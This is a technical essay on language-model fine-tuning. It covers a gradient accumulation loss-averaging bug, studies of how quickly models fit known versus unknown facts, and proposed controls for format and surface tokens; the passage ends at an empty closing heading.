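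Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains what went wrong in Transformers, the company's library for training and running language models. The correct loss is the total over all the mini-batches divided by the total number of tokens that aren't padding. The library instead calculated the mean for each mini-batch and averaged the means:

correct: (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_G) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_G)

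incorrect: (S₁/n₁ + S₂/n₂ + … + S_G/n_G) / G

Here S and n are the summed loss and the token count of a mini-batch, and G is the number of mini-batches. With one answer per mini-batch, the incorrect formula gives the example mean, so users who had chosen the token mean unknowingly trained with the example mean. Larger mini-batches gave a loss between the two means. *Tulu 3* had the same problem and switched to a sum because of it.

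If the two answers with the shared fact were in separate mini-batches, the reported loss would start at 2.03 nats instead of 1.13 and fall by 23% instead of 79%. Two people with the same model and data could therefore get very different loss curves because one had less memory and had to use smaller mini-batches.

Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by the developers of a fine-tuning library, describes how they tracked down the cause. They kept the total batch at 16 examples and found that training loss rose as they split it into more mini-batches. They first considered rounding errors, but accumulating the gradients at higher numerical precision made no difference. When they removed the division and used a plain sum, the curves lined up, so the divisor had to be at fault. According to Unsloth, a researcher named Zhaofeng had found the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered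 it shortly before the fix.

Unsloth also offers a proof that the incorrect formula always gives a higher loss. The proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, so short texts have a higher loss per token. That holds for the two answers with the shared fact, but not in general. If the one-token answer had a loss of only 0.2 nats, the incorrect formula would give 0.63 and the correct one 1.04. The error can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on whether short answers are easier or harder to predict per token than long ones.

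The same error occurs when a program splits a batch across several processors and each one divides its loss by its own token count. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (muellerzr, 2024), by a member of the Transformers team, shows that an exact fix requires the processors to share their counts, which takes extra time. He also reproduced the original error with a small model and found that the corrected version matched full-batch training to about five decimal places.

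Transformers now uses the correct divisor by default, but users who write their own loss function have to apply it themselves. Otherwise, according to *Gradient accumulation* in Hugging Face's current documentation for the library, the program divides by the number of accumulation steps. Other libraries took longer to fix the error. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) report in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that verl fixed it in November 2025, and that OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory still had it in April 2026. They suggest that the error came from pretraining code, which packs texts together so that every mini-batch has the same number of tokens and the two formulas give the same result.

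Limozin and colleagues measured how much the error affects a model's performance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and ran each version three times. OpenRLHF also had a second, unrelated error from a library it relies on, which discarded the gradients of all but the first mini-batch. These are the average scores on six tests, with the standard deviation across runs:

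| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both errors | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Discarded gradients corrected | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 ± 0.2 |

Correcting the averaging raised the score by 0.8 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other. The benefit is plausible but not certain, because each version had only three runs and the differences are close to the variation between runs. The discarded gradients lowered the score far more, by about 5 points.

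The averaging error had a clearer effect on the loss curve. It made the training loss vary more from step to step but barely changed its average, whereas Unsloth had found a consistently higher loss. The loss per token may have depended less on length in these solutions than in Unsloth's data, so that the errors cancelled out on average. The noisier curve still makes it harder to tell at which step the model fitted a set of answers.

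## What experiments on known and unknown facts measured

The loss on a whole answer is a poor guide to when a model has learned the fact in it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of this problem by using answers of only a few words and checking whether the model could reproduce them exactly. The model fitted known facts much faster than unknown ones. This is direct evidence that fitting speed reflects prior knowledge, but only if nothing else about the two groups explains the difference.

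### How the researchers decided what the model knew

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of one-line questions built from entries in the public database Wikidata. One example is "Where is Paris located?", with the answer "France". Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on 12 types of question from the dataset.

Before training, they put every question to the base model with ten different prompts, each containing four other questions of the same type and their answers. For each prompt they took the greedy answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in all. These answers determined the question's category:

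| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples | Questions available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | not needed | 19,528 |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | not needed | 20,674 |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 13,825 |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 27,673 |

The first three categories make up the known examples. "Where is Benedict located?" is an unknown example, because the model's answers included places such as Louisiana and Texas but never Hubbard County.

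An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. This rule rejected a few acceptable answers. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong, and the other 10 were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. The unknown label also seems reliable, since no fine-tuned model in their comparison of categories got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

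The known label is less strict, because the model only has to produce the right answer once. An answer that comes up in 1% of independent random samples has about an 80% chance of appearing at least once in 160. A model that has learned nothing about a person may still give London as their birthplace and sometimes be right. WeaklyKnown therefore probably includes some lucky guesses, and the unknown examples probably have common answers less often than the known ones.

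### Slow fitting and lower test accuracy

Each training set had 6,142 questions, and the proportion of unknown examples varied between sets. Gekhman and colleagues updated all the model's parameters and made 50 passes through the data. Accuracy on a separate set of questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes. By then the model could reproduce most of the known answers but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it could reproduce all the answers.

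The unknown examples did little harm until the model fitted them. If training stopped at the peak, removing them from the data hardly changed test accuracy. With longer training they lowered it, and Gekhman and colleagues summarized the effect with a linear regression:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples fitted ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples fitted ÷ all examples)

In a training set that is half unknown, fitting all the unknown examples should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. Measured accuracy with this mixture fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 passes, also a drop of 4.2 points. This isn't an independent test, because the regression used the same runs, but it shows that the equation describes them well. Fitting unknown examples also lowered accuracy, though by less, on seven types of question that were absent from training, so learning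 where unfamiliar places are can evidently make a model worse at saying who founded a company.

The model lost answers it had been able to give. When Gekhman and colleagues trained it only on unknown examples, its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Another run kept the unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the test questions that the model answered stayed at 61.8% from the peak to the end of training. The model answered fewer questions by the end, so the share of all test questions it got right fell from 36.3% to 34.4%. That is less than half the drop with the original answers, which suggests that fitting the new facts caused much of the original drop in accuracy.

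These experiments are also relevant to the superficial alignment hypothesis. The model got 60.1% of the MaybeKnown test questions right after training on HighlyKnown examples, and 69.9% after training on the same number of MaybeKnown examples. Both training sets had the same format and the same mix of question types, so the difference must come from something other than format. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model to use what it knows, even if most of that knowledge comes from pretraining.

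### Known facts and common answers

The categories are very unevenly distributed over the types of question. Here "[E]" stands for the name of a person, place or work:

| Question | HighlyKnown | Unknown | Size of smallest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country was [E] created in? | 5,459 | 706 | 408 |
| Which country is [E] located in? | 4,387 | 364 | 364 |
| What is the capital of [E]? | 4,160 | 572 | 449 |
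| What type of music does [E] play? | 236 | 1,978 | 236 |
| Where was [E] born? | 369 | 4,170 | 369 |
| Where was [E] educated? | 233 | 3,650 | 233 |

The two questions about countries account for half of all HighlyKnown examples but only 4% of the unknown ones. There are only about 200 countries, and many more schools and universities, so known facts tend to come from questions with few possible answers. Capitals are an exception, since they are mostly well known even though nearly every place has a different one. Musicians' genres are another, because few are highly known even though the list of genres is short.

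A small set of possible answers could speed up fitting by itself. Suppose 1,000 training questions have 50 countries as answers, each appearing 20 times, and another 1,000 have 500 universities, each appearing twice. A model that learned only which answers occur for each kind of question would have a loss of 3.9 nats on a country and 6.2 nats on a university. Training on one occurrence of an answer would also help the model predict later ones, much as it does with a template. If researchers drew known and unknown examples at random from the whole dataset, the known ones might be faster to fit partly because so many of them ask for a country.

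Gekhman and colleagues prevented this by using the same mix of question types in the known and unknown examples. For a training set that was half unknown, they drew half the examples of each type, such as questions about countries or universities, from the unknown category.

Gekhman and colleagues also wanted to train on one category at a time while keeping the number of questions of each type the same across runs. The smallest category therefore set the limit for each type. Only 233 education questions were highly known, for example, so each run could include only 233 education questions. The limits for all 12 types add up to 6,142, the size used in all their experiments. In the single-category runs, the two question types about countries make up 772 examples, or 12.6%, whichever category the model trains on.

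The type of question therefore can't explain why the model fitted unknown examples more slowly. But Gekhman and colleagues don't report matching known and unknown examples by answer length or by how often an answer occurs within a type. Among the questions about birthplaces, the known answers may include more large cities and the unknown ones more small towns with long names. The labelling makes this likely, since a model can guess "London" correctly without knowing anything about the person. Both differences would make unknown examples slower to fit, because frequent answers are easier to learn and long ones are harder to match exactly.

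### Why the answer format explains little of the gap

The training answers contained hardly any format or style tokens. Each prompt was "Answer the following question" followed by the question, and each answer was just a name or a word such as "geneticist". Known and unknown answers had the same format. An example counted as fitted only if the model's answer matched the training answer exactly, so learning the format alone could not make an unknown example count as fitted.

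The models also learned the format almost as well from unknown examples as from known ones. At the peak, the model trained only on unknown examples got 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions right, compared with 98.7% for the model trained on HighlyKnown examples. The first model had learned to answer questions directly even though it could not yet reproduce most of its training answers.

The base model already answered every HighlyKnown question correctly when given four examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning only had to teach it to answer without them, so its fast fitting of these questions mostly reflects how quickly it learned the task and its format. For an unknown question, the model also had to learn the fact, so the gap in fitting time between the two groups is roughly the extra time needed to learn the fact.

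### Format in the first passes, new facts later

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found two distinct stages. They used only HighlyKnown and unknown examples, 8,000 of each, from the same source. Most of their results are for Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

In the first one or two passes, the model became nearly perfect on the known training examples. Its accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%. The model then began to learn the unknown examples, and accuracy on the held-out facts dropped about 15 percentage points. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown examples, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed high throughout.

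They also trained only some of the model's layers. Besides attention layers, a model has feed-forward layers, which process the information at each position and which earlier research had linked to the storage of facts. These are the final accuracies, where 1 is perfect:

| Parameters trained | Known examples | Unknown examples | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.780 |
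| Feed-forward layers | 0.997 | 0.941 | 0.782 |
| Attention layers | 0.946 | 0.010 | 0.931 |
| All, with known examples only | 0.999 | none used | 0.958 |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model learned the required format well enough to reproduce 94.6% of the known answers, but it reproduced only 1.0% of the unknown ones. This puts a rough limit on how much format can contribute.

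The separation may be less clean in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report that models with 7 and 8 billion parameters still forgot old facts when the whole attention block was trained, so they had to restrict training to a single component of the block. They link the forgetting to the models' continued ability to learn new facts.

They also don't describe matching the types of question, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Their four types of question are about a place's capital, a place's country, a work's country of origin and a work's language. Of the capitals, 35.6% were unknown, compared with 8 to 11% of the answers to each of the other types. Going by the question counts in Gekhman and colleagues' test sets, random sampling would make capitals about 57% of the unknown examples and 27% of the known ones. Most capitals occur once as an answer, while countries and languages recur, so this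 imbalance could have widened the gap in fitting speed. It is unlikely to account for a difference as large as 94.6% against 1.0%.

In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalized the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. When they saved the copy after one pass through the known examples, the model learned the new facts at about the normal pace and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. When the copy was the untrained base model, the new facts took much longer to learn. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the penalty then made it harder for the model to learn the format. A model can therefore be slow to learn new facts partly because it has difficulty learning the format, and two training runs are comparable only if they allow the model to learn the format equally well.

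Training on known facts alone lowered accuracy on held-out WeaklyKnown questions from about 15–17% to 4–5%, while training that included the unknown examples left it at about 14%. Learning to answer directly can make some weakly stored facts harder to retrieve, so a wrong answer after such training doesn't prove that the base model lacked the fact.

### Facts about invented places

Kaplan and colleagues then asked why new facts damage old ones. They invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. Some places had plausible names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and the set of possible countries were the same for both, so only the names differed.

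The model learned every new fact, whether it was about a plausible place name or a random identifier. After a million facts about plausible place names, accuracy on known facts had dropped by 39 percentage points from its peak, but with random identifiers it never dropped by more than 4. The form of the answers made almost no difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries in the answers with invented names or random labels, accuracy still dropped by 38 to 41 points with plausible place names and by about 4 with identifiers.

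The damage also increased with the similarity between new and real names. The researchers replaced one or two pieces of the plausible names with pieces of random identifiers and compared the base model's internal representations of the results with those of real cities:

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Drop on known facts after 10,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
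| Plausible name, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Plausible name, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Plausible name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each name has an internal vector k, and training on a new fact changes the scores for the possible answers to an old question by an amount proportional to the overlap between the two names' vectors:

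change in score ∝ learning rate × (k_new · k_old)

If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar vectors, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan. If a random identifier replaces "Bergadena", the score changes less because the identifier's vector overlaps less with Milan's.

Internal measurements support this account and also show the effect of format. Kaplan and colleagues tracked how far the representations of old names moved during training. In the first pass they moved by about 5% with either kind of new name, which the researchers attribute to learning the task format. The movement stopped there with identifiers but continued to about 11% with plausible names. The same format can therefore accompany very different amounts of damage, so it is unlikely to be the cause of the lost facts.

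### Biographies of invented people

Experiments with real facts always depend on an estimate of what the model knew beforehand. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but worried that they would behave differently. For example, giving Barack Obama a false birthplace would contradict a fact the model knows instead of adding one it doesn't. Zucchet and colleagues avoided the need for an estimate by using invented biographies, so they knew exactly which people each model had read about.

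They also tested whether the model had learned the facts rather than memorized the sentences. Each kind of fact could be expressed in 25 sentences. For every person, the model saw 20 of them in training and was tested on the other five. Gekhman and colleagues instead measured fitting on the exact questions used in training, which shows that the model can reproduce an answer but not that it can use the fact in another sentence.

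Every sentence gave the person's name and the kind of fact before the fact itself. Zucchet and colleagues added up the loss over the fact's tokens without dividing by their number, so a long university name counted as one fact, just like a short city name. As a baseline, they used the level of the plateau that their models reached before learning about individuals:

baseline = average over the six kinds of fact of ln(number of possible answers)

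The possible values were 800 cities for both birthplace and current home, 500 companies, 200 universities, 100 subjects of study and roughly 75,000 dates of birth. This gives a baseline of about 6.8 nats per fact. The loss can fall below this level only if the model learns about particular people.

The design also removes the problems that remained in Gekhman and colleagues' data. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people using the same sentences and lists of possible answers as in pretraining. The format was therefore familiar, and answers for new and old people were similar in length and frequency, so none of these factors can explain why the model learned about the new people slowly and forgot the old ones quickly.

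Fine-tuning worked better on people who had already appeared in pretraining. In one run, 8,000 people had appeared often and 120,000 others rarely, and the model could recall about half the facts about the second group. Further training on that group raised its accuracy to almost 70%, without the sudden loss of other knowledge. The runs on new and familiar people differed in the number of people and in pretraining, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of learning speeds. But they show that earlier exposure matters when surface features are the same. The models had only 44 million parameters and were trained only on biographies, so the size of the effect may differ in a large language model.

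Fine-tuning can also lower the loss on content tokens without teaching any facts, as in the earlier example of the 200 birthplaces. Here the pretrained models were overconfident about unfamiliar people, so their loss started above the baseline and could fall to it just because they became less certain.

In another comparison, *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models to give the identifiers of terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard catalogue of traits and symptoms. The identifiers all follow the same pattern, so their length and layout can't explain why some are easier to learn. How fast a model learned a term depended strongly on whether it already weakly associated the term with its identifier. One model could have this association for a term that another model didn't know, which also suggests that the term's wording isn't the only cause.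 Besides this prior knowledge, the speed depended on properties of the individual facts.

### Why long answers are riskier

In experiments with short answers scored by exact match, surface tokens can explain very little of the gap between known and unknown facts. Both groups need the same format, and a model that has learned the format still can't produce the unknown answers. Differences in answer length and frequency could explain some of the gap in Gekhman and colleagues' data, but the size of these differences is unclear. Results from the biographies suggest that a substantial gap would remain without them.

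This conclusion doesn't carry over to long answers scored by their loss. Suppose a known fact has a loss of 0.3 nats and an unknown one a loss of 7 nats, and that training changes neither. The answers also contain surface tokens, each of which goes from 1.0 to 0.05 nats. These figures are invented:

| Surface tokens in each answer | Fall in loss, known fact | Fall in loss, unknown fact |
|---|---|---|
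| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |
| 100 | 95% | 89% |

With one surface token, the known fact clearly looks better learned than the unknown one. With 100, the two answers look almost equally well learned, although the model still has less than a one in 1,000 chance of producing the unknown fact. A small difference in wording could even make the unknown fact look better learned. If the known fact appeared in a less common template, whose tokens fell only to 0.15 nats, the loss on that answer would fall by 85%, compared with 89% for the unknown fact.

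Exact match is of little use for long answers, because a model can state the right fact in many ways. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their categories would need adapting for long texts, where researchers first need a way to compare a sampled answer with the reference. They also say their practical advice, such as removing unknown examples from the training data, still needs testing on long texts.

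Kaplan and colleagues handled long answers by testing the facts separately. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and had another language model pick out facts and turn them into short questions. On 229 held-out questions that the base model had reliably answered, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three passes and dropped to 79.5% after five. The drop amounts to about 17 questions, so its exact size is uncertain. These questions measured what the model retained, but short questions about facts in the training answers could also measure what it learned.

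## Controlling for surface tokens when fitting speed is used to infer prior knowledge

Fitting speed is evidence of prior knowledge only if the model fitted the content of the answers, and only if the known and unknown answers did not differ in some other way that affects speed. The following procedure combines controls that researchers have mostly used separately:

1. Choose the speed measure.
2. Teach the format first, on separate examples.
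3. Score only the content tokens.
4. Match known and unknown examples on question type, answer length, answer frequency and number of possible answers.
5. Run a shuffled-answer control within each question type.
6. Test the model on reworded questions.
7. Validate the procedure on facts that the researchers themselves taught or withheld.

### Choosing the speed measure

Suppose training lowers the loss on a known fact from 0.7 to 0.1 nats, and the loss on an unknown fact from 5.0 to 3.0 nats.

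| | Known fact | Unknown fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in nats | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Fall as a share of the starting loss | 86% | 40% |
| Probability before | 50% | 0.7% |
| Probability after | 90% | 5% |

The model seems to have learned the unknown fact more than three times as fast as the known one when learning is measured in nats. But it still answers the question about the unknown fact correctly only 5% of the time, while it now answers the question about the known fact reliably.

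Percentages rank the two facts correctly here, but they can also mislead. If the loss on a very familiar fact falls from 0.05 to 0.04 nats, it drops by only 20%, half the percentage drop for the unknown fact, even though the model gave the familiar answer a probability of 95% from the start.

For short answers, the best measure is how much training the model needs before it gives the right answer and keeps giving it. Gekhman and colleagues measured this with exact match. One pass through their data took 48 updates, so checking once per pass can't separate facts that the model fits during the same pass. Comparing well-known facts would require more frequent checks.

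The number of updates also depends on the learning rate. Gekhman and colleagues repeated their experiments with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower, and their conclusions held. Kaplan and colleagues chose their learning rate partly by how long the model took to learn unknown facts, so their number of passes means little outside their set-up. Known and unknown examples should therefore be in the same training run.

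The time a fact takes to reach a loss threshold depends partly on its starting loss. If each update shrank every loss by the same proportion, the known fact would need a sevenfold reduction to get from 0.7 to 0.1 nats, and the unknown fact would need a fiftyfold reduction to get there from 5.0. The unknown fact would take twice as long (ln 50 / ln 7 ≈ 2.0) just because its loss started higher. A lower starting loss may well reflect prior knowledge, but researchers can measure it in the base model without any training. Fitting speed adds evidence when the model learns a fact faster than the starting loss would predict, so a report should always include the starting loss.

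For skills such as arithmetic, researchers can use excess description length instead. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a similar quantity as the area between the loss curve and its final level:

excess = sum over examples of (loss before training on the example − final model's loss on the same example)

Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the final model's average loss on new examples, which makes a large difference for isolated facts. Suppose a model learns the birthplaces of 1,000 people, spread evenly over 200 cities, and already knows the format and the list of cities. Its loss on each birthplace starts at ln 200, or 5.3 nats. After training, it remembers all 1,000, but its loss on other people's birthplaces is still 5.3 nats. The area formula gives about 5.3 nats per fact, while Donoway and colleagues' formula gives zero. They intend their measure to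 count only what carries over to new examples, and they also derive zero for random labels. The measure is good for skills but would miss these 1,000 memorized facts.

A shared format can also distort this measure. Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall steadily as the training set grows if training elicits an existing ability, and to rise for a while if it teaches a new one. But learning a format makes the excess per example fall at first in both cases. An experiment with too few examples could therefore end before the rise, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the model already had the ability.

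Reporting only one measure is a mistake if the fall in nats, the percentage fall and the time to the threshold rank the groups differently.

### Teaching the format first

Without a warm-up, the measured time includes what the model spends learning the format, which may differ between the groups. Kaplan and colleagues ran a separate pass of about 500 updates over 8,000 known facts. They used it to protect old facts rather than to measure speed, but it could also serve as a warm-up.

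Another option is to put the format into a soft prompt, as in ProMoT. Wang and colleagues found that a soft prompt absorbed the format much better than low-rank adaptation did. They concede that nothing guarantees the prompt will learn only the format, and their prompt also learned most of the task. An ordinary warm-up may also learn more than the format.

The warm-up should not ask about the people or places that the later comparison asks about. Gekhman and colleagues removed this kind of overlap between their training and test questions by cutting questions from the training set. Bruce Smith, for example, was the subject of one question about his occupation and another about his birthplace. It helps, however, if the warm-up answers come from the same list as the later ones. The model can then learn that a birthplace question takes a city, and which cities are common, before the measurement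 begins.

A warm-up on known facts may give the known group an advantage, because the model practises recalling facts it already has. To check this, researchers could repeat the experiment with a warm-up on invented places named with random identifiers. Training on such places barely disturbed the model's existing knowledge in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. If the gap in fitting speed changes much, the warm-up has affected more than format.

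The warm-up was too short if the loss on surface tokens keeps falling during the measured run, or if accuracy on held-out known facts keeps rising.

### Scoring content tokens

Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or putting all outputs into a standard form. Zucchet and colleagues test recall mainly on the first token of a fact, such as "Charles" in "Charles Darwin". For long answers, researchers can use SHAD to help identify the content tokens, but they should settle the labels before looking at the results.

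Scoring content tokens still requires the warm-up, because the template affects how well the model predicts the content. Suppose the answers begin with the unfamiliar label "Final:", and the base model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.4 after it. Once the model has learned that a name always follows this label, the probability might rise to 0.7. The loss on "Charles" then falls from 0.92 to 0.36 nats, although the model has learned nothing about Darwin.

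A simple check is to rewrite the template and keep the facts. If the content loss changes much, the score still depends on the format.

### Matching the two groups

Gekhman and colleagues matched known and unknown examples by question type. They also removed questions with more than one correct answer, about 4% of the dataset. If someone has two children and the reference answer names only one, a model that names the other would seem not to know the answer.

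Within a question type, the groups should also match on answer length in tokens and on how often each answer occurs in the training set. The number of possible answers isn't enough, because some may be far more common than others. Zucchet and colleagues' no-knowledge baseline is the loss of a predictor that knows how common each answer is but nothing about the individual:

baseline = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q_K ln q_K)

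Here q₁ to q_K are the shares of the K possible answers. If 501 birthplaces are equally common, the baseline is 6.2 nats. If half the people come from London and the rest are spread evenly over the other 500 places, the baseline is 3.8 nats. A model could therefore reach a much lower loss on the second set without knowing anything about any individual.

The best match is a known fact and an unknown fact with the same answer, such as the country of a famous French town and that of an obscure one. The answers then have the same length, frequency and wording, and only the towns differ. This works for countries, languages and music genres, but not for capitals, since places rarely share a capital. For capitals, researchers can match answers on length and use only those that occur once.

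Researchers can check the matching by training a simple classifier to predict from the matched features alone whether an example is known. If the classifier does better than chance, the groups still differ in those features. Matching has also failed if it leaves too few examples to measure the remaining gap in fitting speed.

### The shuffled-answer control

For the control, researchers shuffle the answers among questions of the same type, so every birthplace question still gets a city. They shuffle the known and unknown groups separately because each has its own mix of answers. They then train a copy of the model on the shuffled pairs for the same number of updates and measure its loss on the original pairs. Training on shuffled pairs can't teach the model which answer belongs to which question, so any fall in loss must come from the format or from which answers are common.

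Ye and colleagues shuffled the answers in a small random sample without grouping the prompts by type, which suited their goal of finding boilerplate. When fitting speed is used to infer prior knowledge, shuffling across types would also break the link between birthplace questions and city answers. The loss would then fall less in the control, and the difference would look like knowledge of individual facts.

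In a preview of their experiments, Donoway and colleagues report that excess description length dropped almost to zero when they randomly reassigned the labels. This result depends on the model having nothing left to learn that the real and shuffled data share, such as the format or the common answers, since learning these lowers the loss in the shuffled run too. A large fall in loss in this control is therefore a sign that the warm-up was too short or that the score includes surface tokens.

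Some shuffled questions get the right answer by chance. This happens 2% of the time with 50 equally common countries, and about 25% of the time when half of the people are from London. Preventing it would mean giving every Londoner another birthplace, which would teach the model a false link, so it is better to report how many pairs remained correct.

The control can also hide the format's contribution, because training on mismatched pairs teaches the model to ignore the question, which may raise the loss on known answers. If that happens, researchers can compare only the first updates or, as Hewitt and colleagues did, train on answers with empty prompts.

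### A worked example

Suppose researchers measure the loss on known and unknown groups after 100 updates. These are invented results:

| Measurement | Fall, known | Fall, unknown | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | 60% | 25% | 35 points |
| Content tokens only | 40% | 22% | 18 points |
| Content tokens, matched examples | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| Shuffled-answer control, same content tokens and examples | 15% | 15% | 0 points |

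Scoring only the content tokens removes 17 points of the gap. This could happen if the known answers contained more template wording. Matching the examples removes another 8 points, perhaps because the known answers were shorter or more common. Matching first might have split the 25 points differently.

In the control, the loss falls by 15% in both groups, so subtracting that fall doesn't reduce the gap between them. Those 15 points required no link between question and answer. The subtraction leaves 20 points for the known group and 10 for the unknown group. By this measure, the model made twice as much progress on the links for the known group, while the falls before subtraction differed by a factor of only 1.4.

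This subtraction works only because the control and the real run start from the same model and the researchers measured both losses on the same correct pairs. If they had measured the control's loss on the shuffled pairs instead, its starting loss would have differed, especially for the known facts, and the percentages would not be comparable.

A gap of 10 points could be due to chance if there are too few examples. If the fall varies between facts with a standard deviation of 40 points, 200 facts per group give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points. With 50 facts per group, the interval is −6 to 26 points, which includes zero. Facts in the same run also affect one another, so the researchers should repeat the run with different random seeds.

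The percentages also don't show how well the model knows the answers. Suppose the matched groups started with average content losses of 2.0 and 6.0 nats. They end at 1.3 and 4.5 nats, which correspond to probabilities of about 27% and 1%. The model has not fitted either group, and in nats the unknown group's loss fell further, by 1.5 versus 0.7. Finding out which group the model fits faster would require training it until it reliably gives the answers.

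### Reworded questions

A model can fit a question by memorizing its exact wording. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish knowing that Paris is the capital of France from remembering the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". Testing the model on a new wording helps separate the two.

The new wording should not be harder in itself. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing separately for each person which sentence patterns to use in training and which to use in the test. The model might see "is a native of" in training for one person and only in the test for another. It could then learn what every pattern means, so a wrong test answer would more likely mean that it had not learned the fact.

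Testing with new wording matters most for unknown facts, because the model may have seen a known fact in many wordings during pretraining but an unknown fact only in the wording used for fine-tuning. If accuracy on unknown facts is much lower with the new wording, the model has memorized sentences, and fitting speed on the original questions overstates how fast it learned the facts. Researchers should use the same number of training wordings for known and unknown facts.

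### Facts that researchers taught or withheld

Researchers can only estimate which real facts a model already knew. To validate the procedure, they can invent a set of facts, teach a random half to the model in varied wording before the experiment, and withhold the rest. Random selection makes the halves alike on average in length, frequency and wording. The procedure should then show that the model fits the taught facts faster than the withheld ones. It should show no difference between two random halves of the withheld facts, and any difference that does appear comes from chance or an error in the procedure.

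Gekhman and colleagues' objection to false facts about real people also applies here. Inventing the people as well as the facts leaves out the most common case of new knowledge, a new fact about someone already in the model's training data. A possible solution is to invent people, train the model on five facts about each and withhold the sixth. The sixth fact is then new, but it is about a familiar person and contradicts nothing. Zucchet and colleagues' biographies would suit this test because they have six facts per person.

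The invented names should resemble those in the real data. Kaplan and colleagues' models behaved very differently with plausible place names than with random identifiers, so a procedure validated only on identifiers might give different results with real places.

Donoway and colleagues apply the same idea to a skill. They taught a model multiplication in one notation, then measured how it learned a related task. In their preview, this changed the task from one the model had to be taught to one that training could elicit. They measured how much information each trainable parameter could hold before it became much worse to train only a few parameters than to train all of them. Teaching multiplication first lowered this limit by a factor of about 10 to 100.

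This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two existing skills, because the researchers changed what the model knew. But the early lesson may also have made the model more familiar with numbers and the layout of sums. Giving another copy of the model the same lesson with shuffled answers would show how much of the effect came from this familiarity.

### When controls remove the knowledge itself

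Matching known and unknown facts on initial loss can remove the knowledge that researchers want to measure. Suppose they pair facts to which the base model gives a probability of 5%, a loss of 3.0 nats. Most known facts have a much lower loss, so the only known facts in the pairs are those the model can barely recall. The unknown facts in the pairs are unusually easy to guess, such as the birthplace of someone from a city where 5% of the people in the data were born. The model may then fit both groups equally fast, because matching has left out most of the facts it knew well.

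Researchers should instead match the known and unknown facts on the no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss expected from a model that doesn't know the facts. If this baseline is 5.3 nats for both groups, and the base model starts at 0.7 nats on the known facts and 5.3 on the unknown ones, the 4.6-nat difference reflects prior knowledge, so the comparison should keep it.

Comparing tasks with equal starting scores makes sense when the question is whether an ability is latent or absent. A model may score zero on one task because it lacks the ability, and zero on another because the prompt doesn't elicit an ability it has. Fitting speed is useful here because the starting scores can't distinguish the two cases.

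Matching on how often a person or place appears in pretraining text causes a similar problem. A model probably knows where Paris is because many texts mention it, so matching on mentions would remove much of the difference in knowledge. Answer frequency should therefore mean frequency in the fine-tuning data.

Format is sometimes part of the skill being learned. Wang and colleagues define format broadly enough to include the answer's language, typical length and punctuation. By that definition, writing in French is part of the format of English–French translation, but it is also a large part of the ability to translate. A score that left it out would miss much of what the model has to learn.

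The shuffled-answer control has the same limitation. If a developer wants a model to produce valid JSON, a copy trained on shuffled answers can learn this just as well. Subtracting the copy's improvement from the model's would leave nothing, even though the model had learned what the developer wanted. In such cases, researchers should measure how quickly the model learns the format and report that separately.

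A format warm-up can also improve the content. In the bakery problem, the base model multiplied the prices by the quantities only when it wrote a separate line for each item. If a warm-up teaches this layout, part of the improvement in arithmetic happens before the measurement starts. Reporting scores before and after the warm-up shows that part.

### What fast fitting can still mean

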